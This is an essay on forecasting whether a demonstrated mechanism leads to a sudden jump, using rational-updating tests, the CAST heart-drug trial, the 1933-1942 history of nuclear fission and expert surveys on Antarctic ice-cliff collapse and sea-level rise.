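The law does not require past revisions to cancel out. A forecaster may rightly go from 6 per cent to 50 in a day, so one large move is weak evidence of an error. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) give a test for a whole series of forecasts in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. For someone who revises correctly,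 the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Their example is the probability that two fair coins both land heads. It starts at 25 per cent, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 0 or 100, and the total movement is 5/16 in either case. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which matches the initial uncertainty, as it should.

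Suppose a forecast of a jump goes from 10 per cent to 30 and back, twice in a year, as exciting results appear and fade. The movement is 0.16, yet the forecaster is no more certain than at the start. For a forecast that begins at 10 per cent, total movement by the time the answer is known should average only 0.09. One such series could easily be due to chance, however. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main statistical test only on collections with a total movement of at least 3, or about nineteen series like this one. When they applied it to more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014, they found that the forecasters had moved 20 per cent too much on average.

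A forecast can be coherent and still be wrong. The sceptic puts P(J|M), the probability of a jump once the mechanism has been shown, at 3 per cent, and the forecaster puts it at 50 per cent. Both are coherent, but at least one of them is badly wrong about how likely a working mechanism is to produce a jump.

### When the mechanism works and the outcome does not follow

In one well-documented medical case, almost everybody overestimated P(J|M). Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats in the heart's main pumping chambers, and having more of these beats is associated with a death rate four times as high. Some of these patients die suddenly when the heart's rhythm fails. In the 1980s doctors had two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats very effectively. It seemed natural to infer that the drugs would save lives, and about half of the cardiologists who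 answered an American survey treated such patients with drugs of this type.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987 to check. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describe how the investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent. They had thus shown the mechanism at work in every person they went on to study. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had passed this step, and the investigators had assigned them at random to a drug or a placebo. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after ten months on average:

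| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from irregular rhythm, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for deaths from any cause was 1.6 to 4.5 times the placebo rate, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess. The investigators stopped both drugs but continued with a third, moricizine, which works differently and had slightly favourable early results. In a second trial, 17 patients died during the first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 on placebo, and the investigators abandoned it in 1991.

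In the terms used above, M was that the drugs suppress extra beats, and the predicted outcome was fewer deaths. M was true, but the outcome didn't follow, probably for two reasons. The extra beats may have been more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, in which case removing them would do no good. That alone can't explain why more patients died, so the drugs must also have done some harm that nobody had foreseen. The cause of that harm was still unknown when the final results came out in 1991.

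The formula allows for a mechanism that makes a jump less likely, because P(J|M) can be lower than P(J|not M). A forecaster who lists only the ways a mechanism might fall short will miss the chance that it has the opposite effect. The designers of CAST nearly made this error by planning a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit. The independent board monitoring the trial added a warning limit for harm before any results came in.

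DeMets and Friedman note that earlier trials had not shown that such drugs reduced deaths. This hint was direct evidence about the outcome, but doctors gave it less weight than the visible effect on the heartbeat. A forecaster of jumps can look for similar evidence by checking whether earlier, weaker versions of the mechanism changed the measure at all.

The trial also shows why early counts deserve caution. In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. It did not know which group was taking the drugs, and it judged the numbers too small to act on. Late reports from the hospitals raised the counts for that date to 10 and 22, which showed that the first figures had exaggerated a real harm.

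Doctors may later have overreached in the opposite direction. *Preliminary report* left open whether the result applied to other kinds of patient, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended it to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. A failed demonstration, like a successful one, has a limited scope.

### What evidence of a mechanism is worth

Philosophers of medicine draw different lessons from such cases. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a causal claim "scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies", where dependencies are evidence that the outcome differs when the cause is present. They say a correlation between two things is probably spurious if no plausible mechanism links them. On their view, the antiarrhythmic drugs never had adequate support, because doctors had a mechanism but no good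 evidence of the drugs' effect on deaths.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, replied that a mechanism isn't always needed. People used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and good comparative trials can be enough by themselves. He also thinks reasoning from mechanisms is less reliable than its defenders suppose, because researchers often identify only some of the relevant mechanisms, and even a mechanism they know well may behave unpredictably once somebody intervenes. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. The first trials of sildenafil, now sold as Viagra, found it ineffective against high blood pressure but effective for erectile dysfunction.

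Howick's example of hormone replacement therapy is awkward for both camps. Biologists had a mechanism by which oestrogen should protect the heart, and observational studies agreed with it, finding fewer deaths among women who took hormones than among women who didn't. Then a randomised trial in 2002 suggested that the treatment raised the risk of dying from heart disease and stroke. In the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones had also been more likely to die by homicide, which the treatment could not explain, so the groups had evidently differed in other ways. Some researchers still argue that the treatment protects women in their fifties, but the agreement between mechanism and observation had made people too confident that it protected other women.

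In a letter that Howick quotes, Williamson replied that Howick had misread the thesis. On Williamson's reading, it requires evidence *that* a linking mechanism exists, which a randomised trial might itself provide. Howick finds this circular because the trial would then count twice. In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari thinks the thesis is ambiguous on several points, including which mechanism one needs evidence of, and how much.

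*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents another objection, from the philosopher Bennett Holman. He argues that the main example, the antiarrhythmic case, was one of massive bias by commercial sponsors, so it does not give sufficient reason to rank statistics above mechanisms. If he is right, the fault lay partly with the people who produced and promoted the evidence, and forecasters have a reason to assume a higher rate of false positives when those showing a mechanism stand to profit from it.

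Howick accepts mechanisms as evidence if researchers have identified the whole chain from intervention to outcome, know how each link behaves when disturbed, and allow for complexity and chance in the chain. His example is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that the treatment would help patients breathe better, and a later trial found that it did.

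Unlike a doctor, a forecaster needs a probability and can't wait until somebody has established a cause. She also can't run a randomised trial of a jump that will happen once or never. Russo and Williamson's demand for both kinds of evidence can still guide her estimate of P(J|M). A laboratory result supplies the mechanism, but evidence on the outcome has to come from full-size tests, from use, or from what similar mechanisms did in the past. If she has none of these, Howick's conditions can help her judge how far to trust the chain from mechanism to outcome. A short chain with every link tested, as in the goitre case, can justify a P(J|M) well above one half. A long chain with one impressive demonstration at the start is more like the case of the heart drugs, and the forecast should stay much closer to the base rate.

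## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942

In 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold enormous amounts of energy, but every method of extracting it used far more energy than it released. In 1942 a team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. In between, physicists established the conditions for a chain reaction one by one, and most of those for a bomb. The same result often persuaded one expert but not another, usually because they doubted different conditions.

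### How a chain reaction works

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in most nuclei, it can split into two lighter nuclei. This process, called fission, releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, compared with a few electron volts from a chemical reaction. The energy from a single nucleus is still far too small to be useful, so the splitting has to spread to other nuclei in a chain reaction.

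Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand splits lead to 900 in the next round and about five after fifty rounds. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily. If it is 2, one split grows to about a thousand after ten rounds and a million after twenty. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller said fifty rounds would be enough to use up most of a lump of uranium. A kilogram would take closer to eighty, because it contains about 2.6 × 10^24 atoms.

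Each split has to release more than one neutron to sustain a chain reaction, because some neutrons are always lost. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth report, the official American history of the bomb project, lists four possible fates for a neutron. It can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by the uranium without causing a split, be absorbed by an impurity, or split another nucleus. Physicists now know that a split releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so *k* reaches 1 when 40 per cent of them cause another split.

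Natural uranium loses many of the neutrons that fission releases. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, an isotope (a form of the same element) with three fewer neutrons in its nucleus. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235, but the neutrons from fission start out fast. As they slow down, they pass through a range of speeds at which uranium-238 tends to absorb them without splitting.

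Engineers can get round this in two ways. They can place the uranium in a moderator, a material such as graphite whose light atoms slow the neutrons before they reach uranium again, or they can remove the uranium-238. A moderator suits a reactor, but a bomb has to release its energy before it blows itself apart, and slow neutrons take too long. A bomb needs fast neutrons and a concentrated supply of uranium-235 or of plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium-238.

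A chain reaction also needs enough material in one piece. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume, but they escape only through the surface. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount of material at which neutron production just balances losses.

Whether a bomb was practical depended on its critical mass, because producing each kilogram of uranium-235 takes at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium. The isotopes are chemically identical, and in 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale for any element except hydrogen. A critical mass of one kilogram would therefore mean processing at least 140 kilograms of uranium by some untried method, and a critical mass of ten tons would raise that to 1,400 tons.

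### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's idea, 1933

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that hopes of using atomic energy were "moonshine". Accounts of his exact claim differ. In the version given in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he was referring only to the means and knowledge available at the time, and he was correct. In the version given in a footnote to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he also believed that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, a forecast that proved wrong.

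Rutherford had good reason to be pessimistic about the methods he knew. His colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each hit released 17 million electron volts. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got back. No likely improvement in the machine could close that gap.

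Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. By 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had gone further in 1934 and in effect made a conditional forecast. He thought charged particles would not work, but that if someone found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more of them, "one is all set". The Danish physicist Niels Bohr still thought in 1936 that practical nuclear energy looked more remote the more physicists learned.

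Leo Szilard had the same idea as Landau in 1933, while walking through London soon after reading about Rutherford's speech. He realized that a large enough mass of an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that included the concept of critical mass. He mentioned the idea to the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, but by his own account he "couldn't evoke any enthusiasm".

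Szilard had described a mechanism but had not found a material in which it would work. His first candidate, beryllium, seemed promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He later suspected indium, but his own experiments ruled it out. By 21 December 1938 he had given up, and he wrote to the British Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent it held. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found the reaction he needed. Five weeks after his letter, he cancelled the request.

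### Fission, January 1939

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus must have split in two. Frisch detected the energetic fragments on 13 January 1939, and a group at Columbia University in New York did the same on 25 January.

Robert Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, changed his mind about fission within hours. According to Badash and colleagues, he first "proved" that it was impossible. He fully accepted it after seeing the large pulses from the fragments on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was suggesting that neutrons should come out as well. Soon he was talking about power and bombs.

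John Dunning, one of the Columbia group, wrote in his notebook on the night of the experiment, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that the crucial question was whether fission released further neutrons. This record is better evidence than most of the others because he wrote it at the time.

Frisch was slower to see the possibility, although he had helped to explain fission. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction, Frisch replied that if there were enough neutrons for one, the world's uranium deposits would no longer exist. Rutherford had once similarly reassured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. The deposits show that uranium doesn't explode in its natural state, mixed with other minerals and mostly uranium-238, but they are poor evidence about purified uranium deliberately arranged to save neutrons.

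### What Fermi's ten per cent covered

Around 1 February 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent. The figure comes from Szilard, who recorded his account on tape some twenty years later. According to the transcript in *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi dismissed Szilard's warning with "Nuts!" Asked why, he said there was a remote possibility that fission releases neutrons, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made".

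On that wording, the ten per cent is the chance that neutrons are emitted and can produce a chain reaction, not the chance of a bomb.

Herbert Anderson, Fermi's collaborator, remembered him as more hopeful about the neutrons. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Anderson says Fermi came back from a Washington conference that had begun on 26 January and started listing experiments on the blackboard. Fermi thought it "quite likely" that fission would release some extra neutrons, and immediately designed an experiment to find out.

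The physics supports that expectation. Heavy nuclei contain a larger proportion of neutrons than lighter ones. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron has 144 neutrons. Barium and krypton are a typical pair of fragments, and their most common forms have 82 and 48, or 130 in total. The fragments therefore start with about 14 neutrons too many. They can emit neutrons or turn them into protons by radioactive decay. In practice they emit two or three and decay removes the rest of the surplus, but nobody in January 1939 knew how much each process would remove.

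The two recollections are compatible if Fermi thought fission would probably release neutrons but doubted that there would be enough. If he gave neutrons a 70 per cent chance, and a chain reaction 10 per cent overall, then he gave a chain reaction about a one in seven chance once neutrons had been found. Weart describes the same doubt in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan, then decided that fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons to cause such an explosion.

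These accounts do not firmly establish the number. Szilard and Anderson were both speaking long after the event, and Szilard had been on the other side of the argument. Fermi may also have chosen ten per cent on the spot because Rabi pressed him for a figure. The closest contemporary evidence is a press release of 24 February 1939, which quotes Fermi as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. That statement is consistent with a probability of either ten or forty per cent. The safest conclusion is that Fermi thought a chain reaction improbable but worth testing at once. It would be wrong to cite him as giving only a ten per cent chance that fission released neutrons.

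### The neutron results, spring 1939

Experimenters had to distinguish the neutrons released by fission from those that caused it. Szilard used radium and beryllium to produce slow neutrons, then looked for fast ones coming out of the uranium. He borrowed $2,000 to rent the radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons after a single afternoon's work. Fermi and Anderson also found them, as did Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which published first.

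Physicists found it easier to detect the neutrons released by fission than to count them. The New York groups estimated about two per fission, and the Paris team reported 3.5 in April. To sustain a chain reaction, half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission if each fission released two, but only 29 per cent if it released 3.5. Weart says a chain reaction looked only barely possible on the New York estimate.

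By the middle of 1939 experts who knew of these results held very different opinions:

| Expert and date | Opinion | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard, March | An immensely powerful bomb seemed possible | Probably too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it |
| Fermi, March | Told the US Navy that a controlled reaction or an explosion might be possible | Too little data to predict either |
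| Joliot's team, spring | Industrial power was the nearer prospect; a bomb was many years off, if it ever came | A bomb would need tons of natural uranium |
| Thomson, April | An even chance of a power source, and far less of a bomb | Whether the reaction could be explosive |
| Bohr, April | A bomb was possible in theory but not in practice | Separating enough uranium-235 |
| Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, April | Suggested an explosive to the German War Office | None recorded |
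| Rudolf Peierls, June | A negligible chance of a chain reaction in ordinary uranium | Separating uranium-235 |
| Henry Tizard, September | A bomb could not be made | None recorded |

Bohr's case shows how one discovery can push a forecast in two directions. In February he worked out that slow neutrons were splitting the rare uranium-235, not the common uranium-238. This made an explosion more plausible, since pure uranium-235 would waste far fewer neutrons, but it also meant that natural uranium was almost entirely the wrong material. Bohr thought there was a good chance of an explosion if somebody had pure uranium-235, but almost no chance of anybody having it. On 16 April he told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". At a physics meeting two weeks later, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles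 around a laboratory.

Bohr was broadly right about how much effort a bomb would take, but he wrongly concluded from this that nobody would make one. The United States later paid for one. In the terms of the battery example, he underestimated the probability that someone would commit the resources, which physics could not determine.

Some of the evidence that year made a chain reaction seem less likely. Fermi, Szilard and Anderson tested a mixture of uranium and water in which the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek then visited and showed them they were wrong, because the water also absorbed neutrons, and with less water the uranium would absorb more of them without splitting. Szilard gave up on water and calculated in July that graphite looked much better. Fermi went to Michigan for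 the summer to study cosmic rays. According to *America 1938 through November 1940*, nobody in the United States then did an experiment on a chain reaction until April 1940.

### From tons to kilograms, 1940 and 1941

In June 1939 Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a paper on how to calculate a critical mass. He hesitated to publish it but did so because he thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. By March 1940 Frisch had joined him in Birmingham, and they asked what would happen if someone separated the uranium-235. They calculated that a few kilograms of the pure metal would be enough for a bomb, while others had thought it would take tons. They also suggested a way to bring the pieces together without the bomb going off too early.

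The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was a calculation, so it ranks below the laboratory results of 1939 in the stages set out earlier, but it changed British opinion more than they had. British research on uranium had been close to ending, because even people who accepted the neutron results thought a bomb would need an impossible amount of material. The memorandum reduced the problem to building a factory that could separate a few kilograms, which was hard engineering but something a government at war might take on.

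Their figure was too low, since the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, but the error mattered little compared with the difference between kilograms and tons.

That summer, according to the Smyth report, American physicists could state the problem clearly but were still far from knowing whether a chain reaction was possible at all. They usually guessed that the critical size of a bomb was between one and a hundred kilograms of uranium-235. Separating that much would take at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium for the low figure and 14 tons for the high one. The whole country had produced no more than a few grams of uranium metal, and nobody knew its melting point. The report adds that many scientists felt instinctively that atomic power might never come.

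In the eighteen months after Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, physicists learned that fission releases neutrons, roughly how many, and which uranium isotope slow neutrons split. The remaining uncertainty was how many neutrons would be lost, which depended on the purity of materials that hardly anyone had made.

In Britain, Thomson chaired a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the Frisch–Peierls estimate. Its report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and could be ready by the end of 1943. The members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief. Thomson had shown no interest in Szilard's idea in the 1930s, and in 1939 he had thought a bomb much less likely than a power source. He changed his mind after researchers had spent two years working through his doubts about separation and critical mass.

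In *Fermi and Szilard*, Byers (2002) dates the joint British and American bomb project to late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant told American colleagues about the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

### The first reactor, December 1942

On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started a chain reaction in a large stack of graphite and natural uranium, controlled it and shut it down. They had first built dozens of smaller stacks, at Columbia and then in Chicago, to measure how many neutrons each arrangement lost. In 1940 American physicists had estimated that finding out whether the reaction worked would take a year and $100,000. It took more than two years, partly because the money came slowly. Columbia's contract in November 1940 was for $40,000.

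The reactor proved at full size that *k* could exceed 1, but not that a bomb would work, because it ran on slow neutrons and used no separated uranium-235. Badash and colleagues say it gave physicists confidence that no law of nature was likely to prevent a bomb. Organisers had also wanted a reactor to convince the army and the more sceptical scientists that the idea was not "a pipe dream", but by December 1942 the bomb project was already a year old. Governments had committed to it on the basis of laboratory measurements and calculations, and would have lost that year if they had waited for the reactor.

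### Whether ten per cent was reasonable

Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised Fermi's estimate, asking what clever technical argument could have made Fermi 90 per cent confident of something false. He argues that nobody would have demonstrated a chain reaction by January 1939 even if one was possible, so the lack of a demonstration was very weak evidence against it. He adds that proving a chain reaction impossible would have required some new fact of physics, so impossibility should not have been the default.

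Critics replied online that *possibility* required new facts as well, because at the time of the conversation nobody had seen fission release a neutron. Some also pointed out that most nuclei that fast neutrons can split will not sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 will, but it is the only such isotope that exists in nature in useful amounts. Its half-life is 700 million years, and if that were somewhat shorter, too little would have been left to build a bomb in 1945. One critic said Fermi was no more mistaken than a gambler who gives two sixes a chance of one in thirty-six and then sees them come up.

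Defenders of Yudkowsky's view replied that one suitable material was enough. This seems the best argument that Fermi's figure was too low. If a chain reaction failed in water or in the first mixture tried, physicists could still vary the moderator, purify the graphite, rearrange the uranium or separate the isotopes, and only one of these had to work. A one in seven chance of a chain reaction, given that fission releases neutrons, makes little allowance for so many options.

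In April 1939, once fission was known to release neutrons, Thomson thought there was an even chance of a power source. Multiplying that by the assumed 70 per cent chance that neutrons would be found gives roughly 35 per cent for February. An estimate between 20 and 40 per cent would have been easier to defend than 10 per cent.

Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was still defensible. Szilard had been confident enough about beryllium to patent the general idea, but both beryllium and indium had failed. His record gave grounds for caution about the new proposal, although the surplus neutrons in the fragments made uranium a much better candidate. The outcome is only mild evidence against Fermi's estimate. Someone who had said 50 per cent would have given a chain reaction five times the probability Fermi did, but one event with a ratio of five cannot establish that a forecaster was badly calibrated.

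According to Anderson's account, Fermi took only days to design the experiment that would test the idea, which suggests he considered the question open. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's other complaint, that Fermi mistook a lack of evidence for evidence that the idea was false.

### A separate dispute over precaution

Szilard thought his quarrel with Fermi was more about how to act than about probability. Byers quotes him as saying that the two rarely disagreed on technical matters and that their disputes involved "not science but principles of action". By his account, both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Rabi objected to the word "remote" by comparing the danger to a ten per cent chance of dying from pneumonia.

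A precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the harm the precaution would prevent, is greater than the harm it would cause. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results on fission. Fermi objected that open publication was basic to science, but Szilard considered its loss much less serious than Fermi did. Secrecy would work only if nearly every laboratory joined, so no physicist could take this precaution alone.

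Physicists' decisions about secrecy are poor evidence of their forecasts. Weart reports that Bohr very much doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and doubted that the results could be kept secret, but agreed to try. Fermi disliked the plan but in March accepted the majority's wish to delay publication, until he learned that the Paris team had already published. Joliot refused to join, partly because he expected others to publish first, and his team could then lose the funding it needed for research on nuclear power.

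Cheap precautions were easier to agree on, because even a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify buying some uranium ore. In late April 1939 Thomson and the physicist Lawrence Bragg thought a bomb was much less likely than not, but they still took the matter to the British government. By 26 April a minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

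It is less clear whether secrecy would have prevented much harm. The Paris paper of 22 April, which reported 3.5 neutrons per fission, prompted German physicists to write to their government within days, and a conference on 29 April decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. This supports Szilard's fear that publication would help the Nazis. But fission was a German discovery, and German laboratories could have counted the neutrons themselves, so withholding the results from Paris and New York might have gained only a few months.

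## Collapsing ice cliffs and sea-level forecasts, 2013 to 2026

Researchers surveyed experts on sea-level rise both before and after two modellers proposed a new way for Antarctica to lose ice quickly. This gives a clearer record than exists for fission, where historians have had to piece together physicists' views from letters and recollections. The proposed process, marine ice cliff instability, is a chain of collapses in which each falling cliff exposes a taller one. *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) used a computer model that included this process to project that Antarctica could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100. Experts' middle forecast for 2100 barely moved, but their forecasts for 2300 rose sharply. Results from later models have mostly counted against a rapid collapse this century.

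### How one falling cliff could lead to another

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock hundreds or thousands of metres below sea level. Where a glacier there reaches the ocean, it usually continues as a floating ice shelf, which holds back the ice behind it. DeConto and Pollard describe how this arrangement could fail:

1. Warm air melts the surface of the shelf, and the water runs into cracks and forces them open. Warm seawater melts the shelf from below.
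2. The shelf breaks up, so the glacier now ends in a cliff.
3. If the ice at the cliff is more than about 800 metres thick, over 90 metres of it stands above the water. The stress at the face then exceeds the strength of the ice, and the cliff collapses.
4. In many places the rock slopes downwards inland, so the ice behind is thicker. The collapse exposes a taller cliff, which collapses in turn.
5. The retreat stops when the ice reaches shallower rock, or when the climate cools enough for a new shelf to form.

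An older idea, marine ice sheet instability, also depends on the inland slope but does not require a cliff. Thicker ice flows faster into the sea, so a glacier that retreats into deeper water loses ice at an increasing rate. The two processes can happen together, and losing an ice shelf makes both more likely.

Parts of the sequence have happened in nature, but nobody has watched a whole ice sheet retreat through repeated cliff collapses. The Larsen B ice shelf broke up suddenly in 2002 after meltwater opened its cracks. DeConto and Pollard also point to tall cliffs failing at two glaciers in Greenland and one on the Antarctic Peninsula. These examples are imperfect guides to the rest of Antarctica, since *Modeling ice cliff stability using a new Mohr-Coulomb-based phase field fracture model* (2025) notes that ice can fail differently in Greenland and Antarctica.

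### What the 2016 model showed

The best evidence for the mechanism came from ancient sea levels. Between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, the sea was 6 to 9.3 metres higher than now, though the climate was at most about 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. DeConto and Pollard estimated that Antarctica must have supplied 3.6 to 7.4 metres of that rise. Their older model produced only about 1 metre. When they added meltwater cracking ice shelves and ice cliffs collapsing, the model produced 6 to 7.5 metres.

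They then ran the new model forward. If emissions stayed high, Antarctica added 77 cm to sea level by 2100 in the main run, and more than 4 cm a year in the following century. By comparison, the sea rose by an average of about 3 mm a year from all sources in the quarter-century to 2019. With low emissions, Antarctica added almost nothing by 2100 and only 20 cm by 2500.

The projections depended heavily on estimates of how high the sea had stood in the more distant past. DeConto and Pollard varied the model's settings and kept the versions that reproduced ancient sea levels. The average projection for 2100 was 105 cm when they required Antarctica to have contributed at least 10 metres about three million years ago, but 64 cm when they accepted as little as 5 metres.

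Among the five stages, this counts as a demonstration in a simulation. DeConto and Pollard warned that their rates of ice loss "should not be viewed as actual predictions". They divided Antarctica into squares 10 km across, which is coarse for a process at the edge of a glacier. They also listed several things their model left out, including the full effect of broken ice that jams a narrow bay and props up the cliff behind it.

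The model's match with ancient sea levels was weaker evidence than an independent test would have been, because DeConto and Pollard had used those sea levels to choose the model's settings. The match's likelihood ratio also depended on whether a model without collapsing cliffs could match the past equally well, which was an open question in 2016.

### Two surveys of sea-level researchers

*Expert assessment of sea-level rise by AD 2100 and AD 2300* (Horton, Rahmstorf and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of researchers conducted before DeConto and Pollard's paper. According to RealClimate (2013), a blog written by climate scientists, the survey team listed the 500 people who had published most on sea level in five years, found e-mail addresses for 360 and received 90 replies. For *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300* (2020), Horton, Khan and colleagues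 put the same main questions to a new sample between March and June 2019.

The table gives the experts' pooled answers for a high-emissions scenario, in which the world is about 4.5 °C warmer in 2100 than in 1986–2005. The 95th percentile is the sea-level rise that the experts gave a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded.

| Sea-level rise with high emissions | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
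| By 2100, median | 0.92 m | 0.93 m |
| By 2100, 95th percentile | 1.57 m | 1.65 m |
| By 2100, chance of more than 0.98 m | 42% | 45% |
| By 2300, median | 2.29 m | 3.29 m |
| By 2300, 95th percentile | 4.87 m | 7.83 m |

The 0.98 m threshold comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2013 the IPCC gave 0.98 m as the top of its likely range, with a 17 per cent chance of a higher rise. The experts in the first survey already thought that chance was more than twice as large, so they disagreed with the IPCC before the 2016 model.

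The forecasts for 2300 changed a lot. The first group gave a 5 per cent chance that sea level would rise by more than 4.87 m. The second group gave a 17 per cent chance of a rise of more than 5.61 m, so its chance of a rise above 4.87 m was higher still.

A forecaster can take a mechanism seriously without moving her median much. Suppose she starts with the first survey's distribution for 2100 and allows a 3 per cent chance that collapsing cliffs add another 80 cm. Her median rises by about 1 cm and her 95th percentile by about 8 cm, which matches the difference between the two surveys. If she allows a 10 per cent chance, the increases are about 5 and 25 cm. Other research and a different sample also affected the answers, so the match doesn't show that the respondents gave the mechanism a 3 per cent chance. But such a small shift is hard to reconcile with a belief that the cliffs would probably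 collapse by 2100.

Horton and colleagues asked the experts which sources had most influenced their answers. DeConto and Pollard's paper ranked first, with 19 per cent for 2100 and 13 per cent for 2300, ahead of the IPCC's 2013 report, with 12 and 10 per cent. Horton and colleagues conclude that research on ice cliffs led experts to raise their upper estimates and widen their ranges.

The answers for low emissions suggest that this was only part of the reason. In DeConto and Pollard's model, the cliffs hardly matter if emissions are low. Yet the median for 2300 rose by 46 per cent in that scenario, from 0.81 to 1.18 m, compared with 44 per cent for high emissions. Something else must have raised the low-emissions median, and it may have raised the high-emissions one too. The mechanism fits the change in the upper tail better, because the 95th percentile for 2300 rose by 61 per cent with high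 emissions and 44 per cent with low.

One possible cause is a change in who answered. Some surveys of AI forecasters rule this out by using a matched panel, but these two surveys did not. The second survey drew usable answers from 106 of the 817 people invited, or 13 per cent. The first drew 90 from 360, or 25 per cent, although the 2020 paper gives 44 per cent. Many of the people who declined said they lacked expertise in projecting sea level. Only 13 per cent of those who answered the second survey named ice sheets as their field, so most were judging ice-cliff research from outside that field.

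### Two panels of ice-sheet specialists

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall ran a smaller, more formal elicitation in 2012 and published it in 2013. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held another with 22 specialists in early 2018 and published it in 2019 as *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. DeConto took part, as did Hélène Seroussi and Hilmar Gudmundsson, who later published evidence against rapid collapse.

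The organisers weighted the specialists by their answers to test questions. One question from the first panel asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in a single year. Specialists scored well if their ranges were narrow but still contained the true values about as often as they should. In 2018 each specialist answered 16 such questions, and the final result used only the eight specialists with acceptable accuracy. The test can identify people who are overconfident about measurable quantities, but it can't show who is right about an unprecedented collapse.

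Both panels estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2100. These are the closest comparable figures:

| | 2012 panel | 2018 panel, lower warming | 2018 panel, higher warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming since before industry | 3.5 °C | 2 °C | 5 °C |
| Starting year | 2010 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Median | 29 cm | 18 cm | 43 cm |
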